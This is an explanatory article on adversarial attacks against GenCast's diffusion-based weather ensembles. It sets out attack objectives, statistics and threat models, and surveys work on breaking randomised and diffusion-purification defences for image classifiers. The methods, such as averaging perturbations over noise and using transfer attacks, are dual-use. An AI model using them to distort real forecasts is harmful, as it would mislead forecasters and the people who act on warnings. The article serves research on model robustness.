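# Adversarial attacks on diffusion-based probabilistic weather ensembles

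## How a diffusion model produces an ensemble forecast

An ensemble forecast is a set of weather forecasts for the same period that forecasters use to estimate how likely each outcome is. Weather services have made ensembles for decades by running a physical simulation of the atmosphere many times. Some newer systems instead use a diffusion model, a machine-learning program that generates a sample by removing noise from a random field in many small steps. The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's GenCast.

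*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast using adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to a model's input, calculated to push the output towards a result the attacker chooses. The attacker keeps each change below a fixed size, called the budget, so that the altered input still passes for an ordinary one. GenCast complicates the attack by starting every forecast from random noise that the attacker cannot know beforehand. Whether this noise protects the forecast depends first on where it enters the calculation.

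### Members, spread and event probability

Nobody can measure today's weather completely, and small errors in a forecast's starting state grow into large errors in next week's forecast. A single forecast therefore gives one possible future, with no indication of how far to trust it. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that gives many possible futures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs an ensemble called ENS with 50 perturbed members. According to *Medium Range Ensemble*, a page of ECMWF's user guide, these members all run the same model with slightly altered starting states and physics.

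A forecaster defines an event by a threshold, and the event's probability is the fraction of ensemble members in which it happens. The Met Office, the British weather service, gives an example in which six of 24 members have more than 5 mm of rain at a certain place and time, which makes a 25% chance. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* notes that the threshold is often the point at which somebody has to act.

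Counting ensemble members gives only an approximate probability. If no member contains a storm, the chance of a storm is still not zero, and ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability* mentions 1–2% as a value that a forecaster might reasonably assign. An event with a 10% chance under the forecast distribution will appear in five of 50 members on average, but the number varies by about two either way from one ensemble to the next. The relative error is largest for rare events. According to *Generative emulation of weather forecast ensembles with diffusion models*, estimating the chance of a 1% event to within a tenth of its value would take a well-calibrated ensemble of 10,000 members, and weather centres can usually run only 10 to 50.

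The spread of an ensemble is how much its members differ from one another, usually measured by their standard deviation. Suppose four members forecast winds of 8, 10, 12 and 14 metres per second for the same place and hour. Their mean is 11, their spread is about 2.6, and the forecast probability of wind above 11 is two out of four. A larger spread means a more uncertain forecast. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the spread matches, on average, the size of the error in the ensemble mean.

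### The analysis and the background error

Every forecast needs an estimate of the current atmosphere. Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites measure it only in places, so a weather centre fills the gaps by combining their measurements with the background, a short forecast made some hours earlier. This procedure is called data assimilation, and its result, the best gridded estimate of the present atmosphere, is called the analysis. Imgrund and colleagues describe the procedure as a search for the state that best balances distance from the measurements against distance from the background. In assimilation theory, background error is the difference between the background and the true atmosphere. The true state is unknown, so the analysis is used in its place. Background error gives a natural scale for an attack because it shows how far off an ordinary estimate of the weather already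 is.

### One twelve-hour step

GenCast does no data assimilation of its own. It takes finished analyses from a conventional weather centre and carries them forward in time, 12 hours at a go. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, define the task as drawing samples from one distribution:

p(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹)

Here Xᵗ is the state of the global atmosphere at step t. The expression is the probability of each possible state 12 hours from now, given the current state and the state 12 hours ago. A state consists of 84 global maps. Six show surface quantities, such as the temperature at 2 metres and the sea-level pressure, and the rest show six more quantities, such as wind and humidity, at each of 13 pressure levels. This comes to about 87 million numbers on GenCast's finest grid. A distribution over so many numbers is too large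 to write out, so GenCast only draws samples from it. The model takes two states as input because Price and colleagues found that two worked better than one. The 84 maps leave out much of the real atmosphere, and the earlier state supplies some of the missing information.

GenCast starts each draw from a field of random noise that has the same shape as the forecast and is equally strong everywhere on the globe. The field represents the change in the weather over the next 12 hours, scaled so that changes have a standard deviation of one. The standard deviation of the noise, called the noise level, starts at 80, so the noise is initially 80 times as large as a typical change in the weather.

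The denoiser, a neural network, takes this noisy field, the two past weather states and the current noise level, and estimates the clean field. The network transfers the data from the latitude–longitude grid to a mesh of 41,162 points spread over the sphere, passes them through 16 layers in which each point exchanges information with a wide neighbourhood, and transfers the result back to the grid. A numerical solver uses the estimate to move the field to the next lower noise level, and the denoiser runs again on the new field. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, lists settings that give 20 noise levels from 80 down to 0.03, with a last step from 0.03 to zero. The published formula places the levels closer together at the low end, so the first three are 80, 62 and 48, and the eleventh is below 4.

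The network returns a best estimate at every step, but repeating the step produces one particular weather map instead of an average. While the field is nearly all noise, the best estimate is close to the mean of all the changes that the two past states allow, so it is blurred. Each step leaves some structure in the field, which comes partly from the estimate and partly from the random numbers at the start. The next estimate has to fit that structure, which rules out some of the possibilities. By the end only one remains, and the map is sharp. A different initial random field would have led to a different map.

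GenCast now undoes the scaling and adds the finished change to the current state:

Xᵗ⁺¹ = Xᵗ + S Zᵗ⁺¹

where Zᵗ⁺¹ is the denoised field and S the scaling factor for each quantity and level. Precipitation is an exception, since the model generates the 12-hour total directly. The new state then takes the place of the current one, the current one takes the place of the earlier one, and GenCast draws a new random field and starts again. Thirty such rounds make a 15-day forecast. Only the first round works entirely on analyses. The second has one analysis and one forecast state as its inputs, and from the third onwards the model works on nothing but its own output.

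Price and colleagues write that GenCast uses 20 denoising steps, while Imgrund and colleagues write 40, because they count different things. The solver calls the denoiser twice in each step except the last, which uses one call. The second call, at an intermediate noise level, makes the step more accurate. Twenty steps therefore take 2 × 20 − 1 = 39 calls, the total Price and colleagues give, and 40 is presumably this number rounded up. A 15-day forecast has 30 forecast steps, so one member takes 30 × 39 = 1,170 calls, and an ensemble of 50 takes 58,500. The number of calls matters more to an attacker than the number of steps, because the attacker would have to trace the effect of a change through every call.

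### Where the randomness enters

Random numbers enter each 12-hour step through the starting field and through stochastic churn, a technique in which the sampler adds a little fresh noise to the field partway through and then continues removing noise. With the settings in the preprint by Price and colleagues, churn operates at noise levels from 80 down to 0.75, the first 14 of the 20 levels.

The rest is fixed arithmetic. Let ε stand for all the random numbers in one step, the starting field and the churn together; this is the sampler noise in its full sense. The step is then an ordinary function:

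Xᵗ⁺¹ = F(Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹, ε)

F returns the same weather map whenever it receives the same two states and the same sampler noise ε. The denoiser is the same trained network at every call and does nothing random, so the uncertainty in the forecast comes from drawing different ε. With ε fixed, we can analyze F like any other deterministic function, for example by measuring how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

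In the published evaluation of GenCast, Price and colleagues started all 50 ensemble members from the same two analyses, so the members differed only in their sampler noise. In the preprint they had also perturbed the starting analyses from member to member, as conventional ensembles do. GenCast produces 50 different forecasts from the same analyses, where a deterministic model would produce the same forecast 50 times. The forecasts drift apart over time because each member takes its own previous output as the next input. For Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019, the members' predicted tracks varied widely in the forecast made seven days before landfall and were close together in the one made a day before.

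Each ensemble member has its own draw of sampler noise, but all members share the same two starting analyses. A perturbation in the analyses therefore enters every member's calculation, regardless of its noise. The noise distribution is also the same for every forecast, and Price and colleagues have published it, so an attacker who has read their paper knows the distribution but not the particular draw.

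### Training and resolution

Price and colleagues trained GenCast on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced by computing analyses for past dates with a single consistent system. During development they trained on 1979 to 2017 and validated on 2018. They then froze all their choices, retrained on 1979 to 2018 and kept 2019 for the final test.

Each training example consists of two consecutive states and the true change over the next 12 hours. The procedure adds noise of a randomly chosen level to the true change, runs the denoiser once, and trains it to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean change. This error is weighted by grid cell area and by variable. Training never runs the full chain of 39 denoising calls, and the input states always come from reanalysis, never from the model's own forecasts. Even so, GenCast stays stable over thirty rounds of its own output.

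Training had two stages. The first ran for 2 million steps on a 1° grid, roughly 110 km at the equator, and took about three and a half days on 32 Google TPU chips. The second refined the same network to 0.25° over 64,000 more steps, which took a day and a half. The published scores are for the 0.25° model, which takes about eight minutes on one chip to produce a 15-day forecast. Imgrund and colleagues ran their attack at 1°, where a state has 65,160 grid points and a little over 5 million values.

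### How well it forecasts

The main measure in the comparison with ENS is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For one quantity at one place and time, with M members x₁ to x_M and the value y that came true, it is

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/2M²) Σₘ Σₙ |xₘ − xₙ|

and lower is better. The first term is the average distance of the members from the truth. The second gives credit for the members' distance from one another. Take the four winds from before, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and suppose that the true wind was 11. The members are 2 away from it on average, the credit is 1.25, and the score is 0.75. Four members that all forecast 13 would also be 2 away on average, but they would get no credit, and their score would be 2. An ensemble cannot cheat by spreading its members out at random, because the first term then grows faster than the credit. In the long run the lowest score goes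 to the ensemble whose distribution matches the real uncertainty.

Price and colleagues computed the CRPS for 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), with 50 members for each model. GenCast was significantly better than ENS on 97.2% of them, and on 99.6% of those more than 36 hours ahead. The preprint gives the first figure as 97.4%, from the version with perturbed starting analyses. For surface variables, and for temperature and humidity low in the atmosphere, the gain was often between 10% and 30% in the first three to five days. GenCast also did better on extreme heat and wind at most lead times. Between one and four days ahead, its mean cyclone track was about as accurate as the ENS track at a lead time 12 hours shorter. The ratio of its spread to its error was usually just below one, so it was very slightly overconfident.

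The comparison has some weaknesses. Price and colleagues scored each system against its own analyses, ERA5 for GenCast and ECMWF's operational ones for ENS. They left rainfall out of the headline figure because they have little confidence in ERA5's precipitation data. Scoring against a single analysis also doesn't reward an ensemble for representing uncertainty about the starting state. GenCast represents none, because all its members start from the same state, so this favours it somewhat at the shortest lead times. GenCast's lead over ENS is too broad for these points to overturn it. However, that lead is an average over 2019's weather, with genuine analyses as inputs, and GenCast could still behave very badly on a rare input that somebody has searched for.

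Google scheduled the dataset of its operational GenCast forecasts for deprecation on 15 July 2026 and told users to move to GenCast's successor, WeatherNext 2. It still offers GenCast for research and for comparison with the published papers.

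## What it means to attack a probability forecast

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a slight change to the pixels changes the label, for example from cat to dog. An ensemble is instead a sample from a probability distribution, and a perturbation can change that distribution in several ways, some of which matter a lot to a forecaster and some hardly at all. Whether an attack on GenCast succeeds therefore depends on which changes count as success.

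Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, set out the problem in general terms. They attacked neural networks that forecast share prices and electricity consumption as distributions. Their formulation starts from a statistic χ, a number that one can compute from any single sampled future. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that brings the average of χ as close as possible to a target t:

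minimise φ(E[χ(Y)], t) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b

Y is a future that the model draws at random from the perturbed input x + δ, E is the average over such draws, φ measures the distance from the target, and b is the budget. The choice of χ determines which statistic the attacker tries to change. If χ is tomorrow's wind speed at some airport, its average is the ensemble mean. If χ is 1 when the wind exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, its average is the event probability. Dang-Nhu and colleagues define a yes-or-no statistic of this kind, whether a share price touches a set level within ten days, but in their main experiments they attacked expected returns and expected consumption.

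### Four targets

Let F(X, ε) now stand for a whole forecast, where X is the two starting analyses and ε is all the random numbers used to generate one member. An attacker could target one member, the ensemble mean or median, the event probability, or the spread.

To attack one member, the attacker fixes a single draw ε₀ and searches for a δ that puts a hurricane into F(X + δ, ε₀). This is an ordinary adversarial attack on a deterministic function. It has almost no effect on the forecast, because the weather centre draws its own noise and will never compute the member that belongs to ε₀. Even if it did, one member out of 50 would change the event probability by only two percentage points. If the true chance of a storm is 2.3%, about two out of three clean 50-member ensembles already contain at least one member with the storm. A map of one attacked member is therefore no evidence that the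 forecast has changed.

The mean and the median both describe the centre of the ensemble, but an attack can change one much more than the other. If five of 50 members jumped by 20 m/s, the mean would rise by 2 m/s and the median would hardly move. The median lies above a threshold when more than half of the members do. An attack can therefore make an event many times more likely in the forecast and still leave the median below the threshold.

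Event probabilities are the part of an ensemble forecast most directly used in decisions. In its user guide, ECMWF describes them as the most consistent way to convey forecast uncertainty, and gives as examples the chance that the 10-metre wind exceeds 20 m/s at a given time and the chance of more than 50 mm of rain in 12 hours. Each event is a separate target, so an attacker has to choose a place, a time and a threshold. A perturbation that raises the chance of more than 50 mm of rain may have little effect on the chance of more than 100 mm.

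A perturbation can change the spread without changing the mean, because the same δ can affect members with different noise differently. The four members in the previous section had winds of 8, 10, 12 and 14 m/s. If a perturbation adds 3 m/s to every member, the mean rises by 3 m/s and the spread doesn't change. If it instead moves them to 5, 9, 13 and 17 m/s, the mean is still 11 m/s but the spread doubles from 2.6 to 5.2 m/s. The chance of wind above 11 m/s is still two in four, but the chance of wind above 15 m/s rises from zero to one in four. The spread grows in this way when a perturbation strengthens the wind in members where it was already strong and weakens it where it was weak.

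Attacks on uncertainty estimates have been studied in other kinds of model. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) presents an attack on classifiers that raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in correct ones. Every label stays the same, so checking accuracy does not reveal the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower the reported uncertainty, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it until people disregard the model. In a weather ensemble, an overconfidence attack would narrow the spread and could remove the few members that contain the storm, while an underconfidence attack would widen it until forecasters had little to act on.

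It is hard to change a forecast's spread without also moving its mean. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), the attacker deletes or duplicates data points to change how uncertain a statistical model is about one of its coefficients. The attack reduced the uncertainty, but it also moved the estimate of the coefficient, which was meant to stay fixed. An attacker who wants to keep the mean fixed has to include it in the objective. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) makes this possible by allowing χ to be several numbers at once. For example, a wind forecast with mean 12 and standard deviation 4 has an average square of 12² + 4² = 160. To raise the standard deviation to 6 without changing the mean, an attacker would set the targets at 12 for the mean and 180 for the average square.

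### A worked example

Suppose the forecast wind at some place follows a normal distribution with mean 12 m/s and standard deviation 4 m/s, and the event is wind above 20 m/s. The threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, so the event probability is 2.3%.

If an attack raises the mean by 4 m/s without changing the standard deviation, the probability rises to 16%. An increase of 6 m/s brings it to 31%, and 8 m/s brings it to 50%, since the mean then equals the threshold. The first 4 m/s make the event seven times as likely, but the most likely wind speed is still only 16 m/s, so a forecaster who looked only at the mean would expect a breezy day.

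If the attack instead raises only the standard deviation, from 4 to 6 m/s, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations away and the probability is 9%, four times the clean value. Widening alone cannot take the probability past 50% while the mean is below the threshold, and even reaching 31% would require a standard deviation of 16 m/s, which makes no sense for a wind speed. If the mean is above the threshold, widening lowers the probability. With a mean of 22 m/s, the probability falls from 69% to 63% when the standard deviation rises from 4 to 6 m/s.

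Yoon and colleagues compare whole distributions, so they don't have to choose between mean and spread. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They call a forecaster robust at a given input if any change to the input below a set size moves the forecast distribution by less than a set distance at every future time. Raising the mean wind by 4 m/s is a Wasserstein distance of 4 m/s. Widening the standard deviation from 4 to 6 m/s is a distance of only 1.6 m/s, but it raises the event probability to 9%. Shifting the mean by 1.6 m/s, the same distance, raises it to only 5.5%. A small Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the probability of the rare events that matter for warnings.

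Real ensembles are often skewed or have two peaks, such as when a cyclone either hits a city or misses it. The event probability is then mostly the share of members in which the cyclone hits, and an attack would have to move members from one group to the other to change it. The normal distribution is only a convenient case in which the mean and the spread can vary separately.

### What a small ensemble can show

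So far these are probabilities under the full forecast distribution, which nobody sees. A forecaster sees M members, and the fraction of them above the threshold differs from the true probability p by a typical amount, the standard error, of

√(p(1 − p)/M)

With 50 members, as in ECMWF's ensemble, and a true probability of 31%, the standard error is 6.5 points, so a forecaster could easily see 24% or 38%. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026), which covers forecasts several weeks ahead, gives a more extreme example in which the standard error for a 5% event with eight members is 7.7 points, more than the probability itself.

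Small ensembles are also coarse, because M members can only give probabilities in steps of 1/M. For example, five members can only give 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If the true probability of an event is 31%, all five members will miss it about 16% of the time.

This matters for reading the GenCast results, because Imgrund and colleagues score each attack by the median of five members. The median of five exceeds the threshold when at least three members do, and for a true probability p the chance of that is

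10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 30% this is about 16%. The table applies the two formulas to the wind example.

| Mean (m/s) | Standard deviation (m/s) | True probability of wind above 20 m/s | Standard error with 50 members | Chance that the median of five exceeds 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.1 points | 0.01% |
| 12 | 6 | 9% | 4.1 points | 0.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 16% | 5.2 points | 3% |
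| 18 | 4 | 31% | 6.5 points | 17% |
| 20 | 4 | 50% | 7.1 points | 50% |

A median of five above the threshold is strong evidence that the forecast has changed, since a clean forecast would produce one about once in 9,000 tries. But it gives little idea of the new event probability, which could be 30% or 90%. A median below the threshold doesn't show that the attack failed. If a perturbation raised the chance of a gale from 2.3% to 16%, the median of five would still be below the threshold 97% of the time.

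The median of five members is more useful for measuring how far the centre has moved. If the ensemble's standard deviation is 4 m/s, the median has a standard error of about 2.1 m/s, so a shift of 10 or 20 m/s stands out clearly. Five members give a poor estimate of the spread. Their standard deviation would typically be off by about a third, so a single ensemble of five could not reliably show a rise from 4 to 6 m/s.

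### Telling a shift from a lucky draw

Suppose a study reports that a perturbation raised the chance of a gale from 2.3% to 8%, based on four ensemble members out of 50. A clean ensemble would contain four or more such members 2.7% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on how many perturbations the study tried. Out of 100 perturbations with no effect, about three would produce four or more gales by chance, and a search would keep those three.

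A related problem is that a perturbation optimised on certain noise draws may work for those draws and few others. The remedy for both problems is to test the finished perturbation on fresh noise not used in the search, just as one tests a trained model on unseen data. The clean forecast should also be evaluated on fresh noise, because its event probability is an estimate too.

The test can detect smaller shifts when there are more members. With 50 attacked and 50 clean members, a rise from 2.3% to 31% is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is almost certainly real. A rise from 2.3% to 9%, the result of widening alone, is only one and a half times the standard error, and raising that ratio to three takes about 200 members on each side. Machine-learning models are fast enough for such tests. *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024) describes a 7,424-member ensemble, made with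 a neural network, that gives narrower confidence intervals for extreme temperatures. GenCast takes eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast, so a two-day forecast should take roughly one minute, and 1,000 members would take about 18 hours on one chip.

Running the attacked and clean forecasts with the same noise makes the comparison sharper. The difference

F(X + δ, ε) − F(X, ε)

is the effect of the perturbation on that member and nothing else. If the perturbation adds 4 m/s to every member, five pairs with shared noise would show exactly 4 each time. With separate noise, the difference between the means of two five-member ensembles would carry a standard error of 2.5 m/s, and the shift would be hard to see. The gain is smaller for event probabilities. In the widening example, shared noise cuts the standard error with 50 members from 4.6 points to 3.6. The shared draws still have to be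 fresh ones, since a perturbation tuned to particular draws will look good on them in any comparison.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues accounted for sampling error when defining a successful attack. They classed a share as a buy only if the whole 95% confidence interval of its expected return lay above the threshold, as a sell only if the whole interval lay below it, and otherwise as uncertain. Their 10,000 samples gave intervals about 0.01 wide, and they aimed their attacks 0.03 past the threshold so that the interval would clear it.

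A later experiment on GenCast has no such guard. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) study changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain. For comparison, they use the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which they call AOWF. They selected 219 events from 2022 whose extreme rain GenCast reproduced in a one-step forecast. Their success rate is the fraction of grid points that exceed the rainfall threshold in the standard forecast and fall below it after the intervention. They do not say how many ensemble members or noise draws each forecast uses.

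Selecting events this way makes any intervention look more effective, because some points that exceeded the threshold on one draw would fall below it on the next without any perturbation. A second clean forecast with new noise, scored in the same way, would measure how often that happens. This effect is unlikely to explain much of the result for AOWF, which removed about 95% of the rain in the target regions on average. It could matter more for the weakest of Ueyama and colleagues' own interventions, which removed 31%.

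### What the attacker knows and can reach

The results on GenCast also depend on what the attacker has access to. Imgrund and colleagues assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its trained weights. They justify this on the grounds that developers generally publish the leading weather models, as Google did with GenCast. With the weights, an attacker can run the model themselves as often as they like and calculate how each input value affects the output, but they still cannot know which noise the weather centre will draw.

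The attacker changes the analysis directly, whereas an outsider could only influence the observations that go into it. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that they skip the data assimilation step. They argue that their limits on the perturbation are strict enough to substitute for it, and that future models which take in raw observations would let an attacker calculate the effect of each observation. The first argument is weaker, because altered observations may be unable to produce the pattern the attack needs even when the change is small, and they did not run an assimilation system to check. They also leave out statistical correction of the finished forecast, which they think is unlikely to undo the attack because it would start from the corrupted output.

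Timing is another obstacle, because the perturbation has to be in place when the centre makes its analysis, so the attacker has to compute it before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues propose that the attacker use the analyses from 24 and 36 hours before the current one, Xᵗ⁻² and Xᵗ⁻³, to forecast the two states that GenCast will receive, and compute the perturbation from those forecasts. They address the timing problem in one sentence of the conference version, which the preprint of April 2025 lacks. The error in the predicted states is at least as large as the background error, and the perturbation budget is a small fraction of the background error, so the attacker's error is much larger than the perturbation. The attack may still work, since the sensitivity of a forecast may be similar in two similar states. But they do not report how much of the effect remains when the attacker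 works from predicted states.

Weather centres also issue a new forecast at each time step, so a forecast from a perturbed analysis could be contradicted by the next one from a clean analysis. Imgrund and colleagues note that the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until people had acted on the forecast. They suggest that this could also help the attacker, because each analysis builds on earlier ones and a change spread over many steps could be smaller at each.

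If developers stopped publishing weights, an attacker would have to learn about the model from its outputs. Such attacks usually need far more than 1,000 queries, or trial inputs. An operational model with a 12-hour step allows one query every 12 hours, so even 1,000 would take 500 days. The weather also changes between queries, so the attacker could never test two perturbations on the same state and would need one that works in all weather conditions. Attacking a probability forecast is harder still, because each output is estimated from a limited number of members and so has sampling error. Imgrund and colleagues consider it more feasible to train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts and attack that, though they expect this to be slow too, because the attacker cannot choose the inputs.

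An attacker might instead compute the perturbation on a different, public model and hope that it also works on the target. Ueyama and colleagues tested this by feeding perturbations computed on GenCast into GraphCast, a deterministic Google DeepMind model that forecasts in six-hour steps. AOWF's average reduction in rain fell from 95% on GenCast to 48% on GraphCast, and the share of grid points it pushed below the threshold fell from 100% to 81%. Because GraphCast is deterministic, its results don't depend on random sampling. However, both models were trained on the same reanalysis, which probably helps a perturbation transfer, and the test covers only the removal of rain. Still, transferring a perturbation that keeps half its effect would be much faster than making 500 days of queries.

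## Whether randomness protects the forecast

An attacker who has GenCast's weights can calculate everything about a coming forecast except the sampler noise. This noise may not protect the forecast, and the argument that it does has three premises.

The attacker cannot know the noise, because the weather centre draws it only when it runs the model, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. But a computer generates the noise by a fixed rule from a starting number, the seed, so the centre has to keep the seed unpredictable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* that a diffusion model is effectively deterministic to an attacker who knows its seed.

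Imgrund and colleagues write that the impact of a perturbation also depends heavily on the initial noise. GenCast produces a different weather map from each draw of noise, and a change in humidity that feeds a storm in one member may do nothing in another where no storm forms. They write that randomness makes effective perturbations harder to construct than in a deterministic model.

A perturbation tuned to one draw will therefore tend to fail on others. The centre will use other draws, so the attack should fail.

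Random sampling gives reason to expect protection only against an attacker who tunes the perturbation to a single draw. GenCast's users read a whole ensemble, so an attacker trying to mislead them would aim to shift the ensemble rather than one draw.

### One perturbation, many draws

Take one forecast quantity, say the wind speed at a city two days ahead, and let Δ be the amount by which a perturbation δ changes it in the member with noise ε. We can split Δ into two parts:

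Δ(δ, ε) = a(δ) + r(δ, ε)

Here a(δ) is the average effect of δ over all noise draws, and r is the remainder in a particular member, so r averages to zero. Every member receives the same δ but independent noise. Averaging M members therefore leaves a(δ) unchanged, while the remainders partly cancel and their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

Suppose a perturbation adds 4 m/s to the forecast wind on average, and its effect varies between members with a standard deviation of 6 m/s. The wind then falls in about a quarter of the members, so someone who tested the attack on one member could easily think it useless. In the mean of 50 members, the effect is still 4 m/s but the standard error is 0.85 m/s, so practically every ensemble mean would show a rise. Averaging over members, which forecasters do to reduce noise, therefore also removes the protection that the noise gave.

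The attacker can also choose the perturbation δ for its average effect from the start, because this requires knowing only the noise distribution, which is public. Imgrund and colleagues draw new noise at each of their 50 optimisation steps.

A small a(δ) could still protect the forecast. If every change that strengthens the wind in some members weakens it equally in others, the average effect is close to zero whatever the attacker does. The protection therefore depends on how much the members' responses have in common.

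A model's stability under random changes to its input is not evidence that it resists adversarial ones. The developers of FourCastNet, a deterministic neural-network weather model, repeatedly added random noise to the starting state and found that the mean of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast from the unaltered state. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) optimised the change instead, and the model's 24-hour forecast came out closer to their chosen target, the conditions at 120 hours, than to the true weather at 24 hours. They set no limit on the size of the change, so the experiment shows little about small changes, but the contrast is expected from geometry. In a state of a million values, a random change typically has only a thousandth of its length along any particular direction, while an optimised change can lie entirely along the direction that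 most affects the forecast.

### Randomised defences for image classifiers

Since 2017, researchers have debated whether randomness protects image classifiers. Adversarial images at the time often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this with a method called expectation over transformation, which optimises the average result over random rotations, lighting and camera noise, with new random transformations at each step. They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In a test on 1,000 flat images, altered images received the attacker's chosen label under an average of 96.4% of random transformations. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation.

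Some defenders nevertheless added randomness to their classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each input value and which most attacks follow. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

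Only some of the seven defences were random, and those are the relevant ones here. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it at random. Its designers had attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Their attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Athalye and his co-authors averaged over the full distribution and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step also reduced its accuracy to 0%. In both cases the attack worked by using the average gradient, because the gradient for one draw was a poor guide.

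Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient, such as random search succeeding where a gradient attack fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is not conclusive, focusing mainly on defences that inject noise.

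In 2022 Nie and colleagues published DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it before classifying the image. This process, called purification, is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. They reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned their approximate method of computing gradients. *ADBM* (2024) repeated the test with exact gradients and more averaging over noise, and found 45.83% accuracy.

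To test how much of the remaining robustness came from the noise, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. Most of the robustness disappeared. When the defence drew random numbers both to add noise and to remove it, robustness dropped sharply only if the attacker knew both sets. They concluded that purification works mainly by steering the attacker away from the most effective direction, and that its ability to remove perturbations can be weak.

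Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the same effect in a way that is useful for understanding ensembles. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% under a standard attack, 59.3% under an attack that averaged over noise, and 23.7% when the defence's noise was fixed and known to the attacker. When they tuned perturbations to one noise draw and tested them on another, accuracy was 77.4%, not far below the 86% on unaltered images, so the premise that such perturbations fail on other draws is correct for purifiers. Perturbations tuned to two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08.

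Recent results have mostly been unfavourable to purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, object that earlier evaluations ran the defence once per image, although a real attacker could resubmit the same image until a random draw let the attack succeed. Kassis and colleagues report that purification collapses once evaluators account for this. *TARO* (2026) found 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under Kassis and colleagues' attack, and much better results for the new method it proposes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studied images of web-shop pages read by AI agents. Adding Gaussian noise to the image gave 39.6% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the noise and 12.1% against one who knew about it. The informed attacker averaged over only two draws per step, and the researchers scored the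 result on fresh noise.

Nguyen and Ta (2026) claim in *NADD* that more noise in the diffusion process makes purification more robust. They report a record 44.23% robustness on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and say that the result doesn't rely on spoiled gradients. However, they tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion defences unless it uses complete gradients, so the record is weak evidence of robustness to a stronger attacker.

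### What carries over to an ensemble

Noise protects GenCast less than it protects a purifier. A purifier adds noise to the perturbed image itself, so enough noise can drown out the perturbation. GenCast puts the noise in a separate field, and its denoiser receives both analyses without added noise at every call.

The purifier also classifies an image from one draw. An attack that averages over noise is therefore optimised against the system's average behaviour but applied to a single draw, which is why Liu and Wei describe it as a transfer attack. An ensemble forecast is an average over draws, so the attacker optimises nearly the same quantity that the forecaster reads. Resubmission matters less for forecasts, because one bad member in 50 barely changes an event probability, whereas one wrong answer in 50 tries may be enough to get past a classifier.

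A short calculation gives an idea of how much the noise costs the attacker. Assume that the perturbation is small enough for its effect on each member to be proportional to its size. Let every member's gradient have length G, let two members' gradients have correlation ρ on average, and let the perturbation have length b. If the attacker knows the noise of one member and attacks only that one, the best possible effect is bG. If the attacker wants the largest average effect over all draws, the best perturbation points along the average gradient. The squared length of that average is the mean product of two independent gradients, which is ρG², so the effect is

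b G √ρ

Liu and Wei measured a ρ of 0.08, which makes √ρ 0.28. At that value, the attacker gets 28% of the effect that they could have on a single known member, and would need a perturbation about three and a half times as large to make up the difference. This is a real disadvantage, similar to the one that expectation over transformation had in 2017.

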